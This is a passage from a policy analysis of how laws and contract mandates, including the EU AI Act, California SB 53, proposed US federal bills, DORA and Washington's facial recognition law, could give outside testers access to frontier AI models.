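The Commission can request access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This access may be shallower than it sounds, because source code shows how a company trains and runs its model, but most of what the model can do depends on the weights, which the article does not mention. "Technical means" is probably broad enough to cover fine-tuning or supervised work with the weights. It is less clear that the Commission could make a developer produce a helpful-only version if none already existed. The Act leaves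 the detailed arrangements for evaluations to separate Commission rules.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is more specific. Developers that sign it agree to give evaluation teams, where appropriate, access to the model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. No American contract text for AI goes this far. But signing is voluntary, so the deepest access described in the European system depends partly on developers agreeing to provide it. Meta refused to sign in 2025. It still has to obey the Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does.

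### Which models the Act reaches

The Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Developers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties, even if they publish the weights. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The Commission can therefore test models that a purchasing condition would not normally cover, such as a companion app's underlying model or a powerful open-weight model.

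The Act is much weaker before a model is released. It does not apply to research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Developers have to assess their models' risks, but the Commission has no clear right to run its own tests on a model a month before launch.

The Act's coverage of models that stay inside the company is also unclear. Its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes, with some conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Commission could rely on that sentence, and a developer would reply that it had never put the model on the market. The most developed mandate for testing access may therefore not cover the unreleased models described to Mills by worried employees at Anthropic and OpenAI.

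A company can also avoid the Act by keeping its products out of the EU. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models there, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Leaving the EU market costs a developer far more than losing one agency's contract, but a company may decide that withholding a single product is worth the lost revenue.

### What a refusal costs

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if the developer ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer. If Anthropic's 2026 revenue were double its first-half figure, the largest possible fine would be about $980 million, almost five times the full value of its Pentagon agreement.

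In the earlier hypothetical example, giving testers 30 days with an unreleased model would cost the developer $50 million, while refusing would cost it only $6 million in lost business. A developer that also faces a $980 million fine for refusing should agree even if it thinks the Commission has only a one-in-ten chance of imposing it, because the expected fine is $98 million.

The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It must hear the developer's side before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the decision in court, so a determined company could delay enforcement until the model in dispute was out of date.

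These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. Developers have until August 2027 to make models already on the market in August 2025 comply. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a formal evaluation or a fine for refusing one. Four months is too short to call the powers a failure, but nobody yet knows how the Commission will respond when a developer refuses an evaluation.

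### How Europe got access to Mythos

Europe's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos models is the closest thing to a trial of those powers. Anthropic restricted Mythos to approved organisations because of its hacking abilities, and European officials wanted to examine it. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that negotiations took five months before the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test the model. The Commission announced the access on September 10. By then selected partners had been using Mythos 5 for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

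The threat of a fine may have helped secure the deal, which came less than six weeks after the Commission gained its powers. But AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) and Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) both describe negotiations or discussions, not a legal demand. The access also went to ENISA, not to the AI Office, which holds the power to evaluate models. BDM reports that ENISA was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra too, which suggests that developers had reasons to cooperate besides a dispute over one model.

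In June, a US export control order complicated the negotiations by barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5. The Commission responded that such controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Two weeks after the order, US officials let Anthropic restore the model, but only to certain American organisations (Euronews, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 to certain US organisations*, 2026). Anthropic therefore could not have given ENISA the model for part of the summer, even if it had wanted to.

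Any mandate over a foreign company is weaker if the company's own government forbids compliance. If the EU's powers had already been in force in June, Anthropic could have faced a European fine for refusing access and an American penalty for granting it. The Commission would have had to negotiate with the US government as well as the company.

Britain has no statute requiring access, but its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, before launch. Its testers were skilled and had a good working relationship with the developer, and they got access earlier than regulators in a much larger market whose legal powers were about to take effect. However, Britain has no remedy if a developer changes its mind, as it found with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Mythos episode shows that a mandate alone does not produce quick access, but it is little evidence of what happens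 when a developer defies one.

### What California and New York require

American state laws on frontier models give outsiders much less access than the EU's do. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

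SB 53 gives neither the state nor anyone else a right to test a model. A developer could comply with it while truthfully stating that outsiders played no part in its assessments. The 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed would have required annual independent audits, but legislators left that requirement out of SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. The governor signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to resemble California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. That office can read what developers file, but the law does not entitle it to examine the models.

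| Law | Right to test | What developers must disclose | Largest fine | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints | Technical documents on request; public summary of training data | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 for the Commission's powers |
| California SB 53 | None | Risk framework, reports on new models, incidents | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
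| New York RAISE Act | None | Similar to California, with faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |

On average, Anthropic took in $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, so the fines alone would not deter a leading developer. Bad publicity and the state attorney general's attention may matter more.

SB 53 covers developers' internal use of their own models, which purchasing does not. It requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, and it bars them from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers. A state official could therefore learn about a risky model that no agency can buy, though only from the developer's summary or an employee's report.

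*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends starting with disclosure. Because AI changes so quickly, legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. Reports from developers give later legislators information to work from. This is a reasonable case for a first law, but the report does not treat disclosure as enough and recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models. Illinois has since adopted a similar approach, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes in terms of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

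On the first day of the new session in December 2026, California legislators introduced a group of AI bills, some of them on independent oversight of frontier developers (Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026)). One would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). That would go much further than the state's current law, under which the state mostly reads what companies send it.

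### Three federal proposals

Congress has not passed a direct mandate, but members had made three proposals by early December 2026. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it still in committee. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow (Targeted News Service). Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of their SAFE AI Act the same day. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

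The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two layers of outside checking. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to check that it followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

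The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, distinguishes the annual audit from the licensed verifier's review. The audit establishes only whether a company did what it promised, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The verifier has to judge whether the company's precautions are good enough.

The verifier would continually assess the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes access to unredacted material, well beyond what the public would see. The bill defines an assessment as a review of how the company manages risk, not as a test of each model. But an organisation seeking a licence must submit the benchmarks and methods it plans to use, and it could lose the licence if models it verified turned out to be unsafe. That risk gives a verifier good reason to insist on testing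 the models itself.

The FRONTIER Act would also cover models that a developer never sells. A developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and large developers would have to report catastrophic risks from internal use. Covering internal use is the Act's clearest advantage over purchasing, and arguably over the EU AI Act too.

In ordinary cases the developer would still decide when to release a model. The commerce secretary could suspend development or deployment only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill ties that risk to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Each lesser violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. That maximum is about 1% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the first half of 2026, but over a year it would add up to $365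 million.

The SAFE outline resembles FRONTIER in its main features. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, and Maloy promises "an outside set of eyes" to check developers' work. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. Most of the requirements would start 18 months after the bill became law. Its sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the wording, so the most important detail for testers, how much an outside checker could see, could still change.

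Schiff presents the MONITOR Act as a package of guardrails on the most advanced AI development (Targeted News Service). In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and wanted a law to require them at every company. These monitors could watch a model during training, months before it went on sale, which would address the problem of one-week testing windows. But working inside a company would not by itself give them the right to test its models. A monitor who could only attend meetings and read reports would learn less about a model's hacking skills than a tester with an account and a month to use it.

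| Proposal | Outside checker | When and with what access | Power to stop a model | Start after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Third-party auditor; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Annual audit of compliance; continuing assessment with unredacted material | Emergency suspension of development or deployment | Rules within 180 days; frameworks and audits within a year |
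| SAFE AI Act, outline | Outside reviewer of developers' work | Before wide use, in Maloy's description | Emergency authority | 18 months for most requirements |

In September, senators drafting an AI bill were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell then published her own principles, which included a role for federal testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)).

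The stalemate is the best practical argument for purchasing. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argue instead for mandatory, independent audits in an open letter to the Senate, where they write that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". Purchasing conditions are a little stronger than voluntary commitments, but the groups' description is accurate for models that agencies don't buy.

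### Late starts and missing testers

Direct mandates start slowly, which is a serious objection to them. If Congress passed the July version of FRONTIER on July 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due around the end of that year and the first audits by July 2028. If SAFE passed on the same day, most of it would take effect in January 2029. By comparison, GSA took about seven months to turn its first draft clause into a final one. Developers may release several generations of models while regulators are still writing the rules.

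Some of this delay is avoidable. Congress could put an emergency power to stop a model into effect immediately, since that power doesn't require a licensed profession of auditors, and phase in the rest. Agencies could keep using purchasing conditions in the meantime. But if a law requires outsiders to judge whether a company's precautions are adequate, someone must first write the standards for judging them.

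A mandate also needs testers who can judge the systems, because it obliges a developer to give access but does not supply the people to do the testing. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, raises this problem in a close reading of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. The framework's force would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff, and the office's small budget would also limit any other mandate that relied on it.

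FRONTIER would use private verifiers to avoid the shortage. That spreads the work, but the developer chooses and pays its own examiner, as cloud companies usually do under FedRAMP. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry and to disclose their sources of funding. For the annual audits, neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The Government Accountability Office would also have to report every year on whether the auditors had stayed independent (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong).

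Strict independence rules could also exclude many of the people who know how to test frontier models, since they now work for developers or, like Apollo Research, test models on their behalf. Without them, the first verifiers may be independent but inexperienced. Allowing them to serve would mean they examine companies they hope to work for again. Congress can't resolve this trade-off in the text of a bill, and it may take several years of paid work to build a pool of testers who don't depend on a few developers.

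### When testers run out of time

A mandate for pre-release testing also has to specify what happens when the testers are late. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal, the evaluator could not block a release, and a deadline would let the developer release a model even if testing was unfinished.

A hypothetical example shows why this is hard to fix. Suppose a government office can test two models at a time and needs 20 business days for each pair. Five developers each submit a model on the same day. The office finishes two after four weeks, two more after eight and the last after twelve. If the law lets developers release their models after 30 days, three of the five reach the public without a completed test. If developers have to wait for a result, the last one waits twelve weeks, eight of them because its rivals were ahead of it in the queue.

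Hiring more testers would shorten the queue, and a quick first check could pick out the models that need a full evaluation. Legislators would still have to decide who bears the burden of a delay. A firm deadline puts it on the public and gives developers some reason to be slow in providing what testers need. Legislators could easily remove that incentive by having the testing period begin only when testers have working access.

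FRONTIER and SAFE mostly avoid the dilemma because neither ordinarily makes release wait for a test. The drawback is that a verifier's concerns may not stop a release unless the danger is severe enough for the commerce secretary to intervene.

### Secrets, costs and who is exempt

Developers worry about handing over model weights or lists of unfixed security flaws, because a regulator that holds them becomes a target for spies. This is a good reason to choose the method of access carefully, but a weak argument against a mandate, because the same risks arise when a developer gives access voluntarily or under a contract. Testers can often work at the developer's offices, as the experts in Minnesota's breath-test case did. The AI Act also binds officials to confidentiality, and FRONTIER would require a secure way to submit reports.

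The objection that compliance costs too much is weakest for the companies with the heaviest duties, since a company that has spent $10 billion on AI can afford a verifier. Delays and the staff time needed to answer several regulators with different forms would probably be a bigger burden than the verifier's fee.

High thresholds create the opposite problem. A developer that trained a dangerous model cheaply could avoid all of FRONTIER's outside checks, although it would still have to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents. The July text lets officials raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training becomes cheaper, Congress would have to pass another law to cover smaller developers.

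### How a mandate can be undone

A statute is harder to cancel than a memorandum. The Trump administration replaced the Biden rules for buying AI, but it could not have replaced an act of Congress the same way. Governments can still weaken a mandate without repealing it. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, most of which had not yet taken effect, and legislators later accepted a delay. A hostile administration could also deny the testing office adequate funding or decline to open cases.

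FRONTIER has some protection against this. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and then seek penalties themselves, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the president's appointees. Under GSA's clause, nobody else can use the right to test if federal officials decide not to.

The larger risk may be a weak federal law that replaces stronger state laws. The Senate draft would have overridden state AI laws, and the Great American AI Act, the earlier draft on which FRONTIER is based, included a three-year restriction on states (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Newsweek reports that the draft, if adopted as written, could conflict with some of California's new testing proposals. FRONTIER narrowed the restriction, and SAFE's sponsors want to let states go further.

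In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. If Congress passed a law like that and also stopped states from requiring more, outsiders could have less access than they would have had without a federal mandate.

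## Laws that require access terms in contracts

A legislature that isn't ready to regulate AI developers can instead bar some of their customers from signing any contract that lacks a right to test. The law binds the buyer, so the vendor can still sell to someone else. European financial firms and Washington State public agencies both buy technology under such laws.

### Why it helps if every buyer must insist

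In the invented example of pooled buying, 40 cities acting together could get a black-box test that none could get alone. But the vendor can offer one city a discount to drop the testing clause, then tell the next city that its neighbour didn't need the clause. If state law bars all 40 from signing without it, their negotiators are in a stronger position because they have no authority to give it up. The discount then achieves nothing, and the vendor has to choose between a $1 million test and losing $2 million in profit.

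The law also helps vendors that would accept a test but worry about losing sales to competitors that refuse, because every bidder faces the same condition.

This works only if one test serves all the buyers. If each of the 40 cities ran its own test, the vendor would face $40 million in costs and leave the state. The buyers must also be able to manage without the product. If they can't, a refusal hurts them as much as the vendor, and they will ask legislators for an exemption.

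### How European banks got audit rights on paper

As European banks moved their computing to outside suppliers, their supervisors wanted to be sure someone could inspect those suppliers. In 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, issued guidelines on outsourcing. Under these guidelines, a bank's contract to outsource a critical or important function should give both the bank and its supervisor full access to the supplier's premises and unrestricted rights of inspection and audit. The EU's markets authority issued guidelines on cloud services in 2021. Both sets of guidelines were addressed to financial firms and their supervisors, not to the suppliers.

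These requirements had some effect. The big cloud companies wrote special terms for financial customers, and several European banks and insurers formed the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group to audit providers jointly. The group audited Google Cloud in 2020. A small bank asking alone would probably have got much less access.

Legislators still thought the problem needed a law, and in December 2022 they passed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Its preamble records that financial firms often struggled to negotiate terms that met their regulators' requirements, and also had difficulty enforcing access and audit rights already in their contracts. Suppliers sold the same standard service to every kind of customer, and many contracts gave banks no good way to monitor subcontractors. American contractors made similar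 complaints about passing GSA's clause on to model developers, but the banks had these difficulties despite having far more money and lawyers than a typical integrator.

### What DORA requires

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to most of the EU's roughly 22,000 financial firms. Article 30 lists what their technology contracts must contain. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the firm, anyone it appoints and its supervisor "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". No other contract or company policy may limit these rights, and the supplier must cooperate fully with inspections. The firm and supplier can agree on another form of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights.

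The supplier must also take part in the firm's threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems. Only the more important financial firms have to run these tests. Article 26 lets several firms share one test of a common supplier, which saves the cost of separate tests.

Legislators thought even compulsory contract terms would not be enough. A bank can examine its own supplier, but the larger danger was that thousands of firms depended on the same few companies, so a failure at one could spread through the financial system. National supervisors lacked the tools to assess that risk. If they all audited the same supplier separately, the supplier would face many overlapping requests and each supervisor would see only part of the risk.

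DORA therefore adds direct supervision of critical suppliers, which the EU's three financial supervisory authorities designate under Article 31. One of the authorities becomes each supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents and inspect premises. A supplier that refuses can face a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, the maximum would be about $900,000 a day and $160 million in total, roughly a sixth of the largest fine it might face under the EU AI Act.

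Suppliers face these penalties for refusing access, but not for refusing to fix the problems inspectors find. The overseer can only recommend repairs, and the supplier has 60 days to agree or explain why not. If the explanation is poor, the overseer can name the supplier publicly. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, so the strongest sanction still works through the supplier's customers.

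Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent, and the local government must not object. DORA partly makes up for this by allowing financial firms to keep using a critical supplier from outside the EU only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. But the supplier's engineers or computers may still be outside the EU.

### Results so far

The authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers on November 18, 2025, more than six years after the EBA's 2019 guidelines (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They based their choice partly on registers in which financial firms record their technology contracts. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP, IBM, Bloomberg and Deutsche Telekom, along with data centre operators and specialist financial technology firms.

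There is little evidence that access has improved. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited, even though the list covered some EU subsidiaries. The first annual report on technology failures under DORA attributed a third of them to outside suppliers (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). That finding supports the decision to supervise suppliers, but it doesn't show whether banks can now inspect them more easily.

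In October, 21 months after DORA began to apply, Liber (2026) wrote in *Securing NIS2, DORA compliance in the cloud supply chain* that customers of online software services often still had little view of their providers' security controls. In December, Clancy (2026) wrote in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that the authorities had been urged to act on large technology companies' poor patching. Overseers can already make recommendations about patches, so either they had not done so or their recommendations had not been enough.

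The broad wording has also caused problems. A question published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance and pensions authority, described "unrestricted rights of access" as very troublesome and cited a conflict with a national communications law. Detailed European Commission rules let a firm rely on a supplier's certificates and audit reports if it meets several conditions, including keeping the right to conduct individual and pooled audits. Many firms will presumably rely on these documents without visiting the data centre.

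DORA is good evidence that a law can put access terms into thousands of contracts at once. It is also evidence against relying on those terms alone, because legislators added a direct mandate after watching banks try for years to get access through contracts.

### Washington's facial recognition law

Washington's law is much closer to AI testing. The legislature passed it in 2020 with Microsoft's support, and it took effect in July 2021. Under *RCW 43.386.050*, a state or local agency that deploys a facial recognition service must require the provider to offer a programming interface "or other technical capability" for independent tests. The tests measure accuracy and unfair differences in performance between groups, such as people of different races, ages or genders.

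Suppose a county sheriff uses a service to match photographs of suspects. A university researcher could send it thousands of labelled photographs through the interface and count the false matches for each group. The researcher would have only black-box access, but this kind of test rarely requires more. If the test finds unfair differences, the provider must prepare and carry out a plan to reduce them within 90 days, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. None of the American contract texts for AI gives independent researchers comparable access.

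The provider still has a good deal of control, however. It chooses the technical method, and the tests must be "legitimate, independent, and reasonable", which leaves room for dispute over who qualifies and how many photographs a test may use. The provider does not have to offer access that would increase the risk of cyberattacks or disclose proprietary data, although it bears the burden of minimising those risks.

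The Washington State Legislature's *Facial Recognition* chapter exempts some uses of the technology entirely. The exemptions cover federal regulations and orders, airports and seaports, and the state licensing department's work on driving licences and identity cards.

It is hard to tell from outside how much testing the interface requirement has produced. The section doesn't require anyone to run an independent test or publish the results. State agencies must file accountability reports on their facial recognition services, and the state posts them on WaTech's *Facial Recognition* page, which is a good starting point for researchers. A separate section, the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 43.386.040* (2023), requires agencies to test a service in operational conditions before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. But agencies must follow all of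 the developer's guidance during the test, which gives the developer some influence over it.

A state is also a small market for a large technology company. In June 2020, a few months after the law passed, IBM left the general facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of the technology to American police. They were responding to protests over policing rather than to Washington's testing requirement, but their decisions showed that such companies can give up this kind of government business without much harm.

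### How far the two cases carry over to frontier models

DORA already applies to AI to some extent. It defines technology services broadly enough to include a model that a bank uses over the internet, so a European bank that relies on one for a critical function should have Article 30's audit rights in its contract. AI developers may also come under direct supervision. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on December 2, 2026, said specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for critical suppliers in future. The authorities have not designated Anthropic or OpenAI as critical suppliers and have set no timetable.

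One official said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. DORA lets suppliers apply for designation, and a developer might prefer one expert overseer to audits by hundreds of banks.

DORA also covers developers that sell through other companies better than GSA's clause does. When the authorities decide whether a supplier is critical, they count financial firms that depend on it indirectly, through subcontractors. They could therefore designate a developer whose model reaches banks only through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The developer would then owe its duties to the overseer, regardless of its contract with the cloud company.

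Whether a similar law would work for AI depends mostly on how many buyers it covers and how wealthy they are. A law that covered only public buyers would threaten very little of a leading developer's revenue. It would greatly help cities dealing with ordinary vendors, but it would help the federal government less, because GSA already buys for much of it. A law that also covered banks, insurers, hospitals and power companies would put far more revenue at stake. The Paperjam article *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA* describes a European Central Bank warning that finance is concentrating its AI use among a few American suppliers. That dependence makes banks valuable customers but also makes it hard for them to leave.

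Suppose a developer makes $200 million a year in profit from these regulated buyers, another invented figure, and the law forbids the buyers to use a new model until testers have had it for 30 days. In the earlier example, 30 days of early access cost the developer $50 million, mostly because the whole release had to wait. Under this law, it would be cheaper for the developer to release the model to everyone else on schedule and make only the banks wait a month. The law would then ensure testing before banks used the model, but not before the public did.

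Laws that require access terms in contracts are even weaker for models that a developer does not release. DORA inspections cover systems that a supplier uses to provide services to financial firms, or that contribute to those services, which normally excludes unreleased research models.

Frontier testers also examine different things from those the two existing laws cover. DORA's overseers assess whether a supplier is secure, reliable and well managed, mostly by checking its controls. An inspector could confirm that a developer guards its weights properly without learning whether the model can design a pathogen. Washington's law does require access for testing the system's behaviour, but only for accuracy and bias.

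### What a law for AI would need to say

The law would first have to list the buyers it covers and bar them from waiving the testing terms. Legislators could allow exceptions for emergencies, but a regulator should grant them and publish the reasons. Otherwise vendors will go back to bargaining with one buyer at a time.

Depth needs concrete wording. "Unrestricted" invites disputes, and Washington's "chosen by the provider" leaves too much to the company being tested. The law could set a minimum for each kind of test:

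- For bias and accuracy, bulk questioning of the product as its users see it, with no limit low enough to spoil the statistics.
- For dangerous abilities, a version without safeguards and a chance to fine-tune the model.
- For hidden behaviour, supervised access to the model's internal activity.

A city buying a benefits chatbot would need only the first of these. A regulator could decide when a model is capable enough to need the others, so that small vendors do not have to meet requirements written for OpenAI.

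The law could give testers 20 business days, counted from the day their access works, before any covered buyer puts a new model into service, and a shorter period after each major update. A developer could still release the model to other customers first and make banks wait. If legislators want tests before public release, they have to rule this out. They could allow covered buyers to use a model only if its developer had given testers access before releasing it to anyone. In the invented example, refusing would then cost the developer $200 million a year and agreeing would cost $50 million, so it should agree. It probably would not agree if the law covered only public agencies.

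Buyers should not have to do the testing, because most don't know how. DORA requires penetration testers to have proven expertise and insurance, and either accreditation or a formal code of conduct. It also funds oversight through fees on critical suppliers. An AI law could charge a similar fee but have the regulator assign the testers, so that developers pay for the work without choosing who does it. One test should count for every covered buyer.

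Neither existing law ensures that the public sees the results. Under DORA, authorities receive a summary of a penetration test, which is appropriate because the results describe security weaknesses. For AI, the law could require testers to publish their methods, the access they had and their main findings, after giving the developer a fixed time to fix dangerous flaws. The test questions and any instructions for causing harm would stay secret.

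Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but it should affect where and how a test takes place, not whether it happens. A developer that objects to sending out a model without safeguards could let testers use the model on its own computers. If it claims that even this would expose its secrets, it should have to prove that to the regulator.

Finally, the law would have to place a duty on the model developer as well as on the integrator that sells the product, because the integrator often can't pass its own duty on to the developer. The law could require any developer whose model is in a covered product to give the testers access or pay a fine, even if the developer has no contract with the buyer. That would be a direct mandate, though a narrower one than legislators could write, because a developer could avoid it by staying out of the covered market. It would also have to win a vote in the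 legislature, which supporters of purchasing had hoped to avoid.
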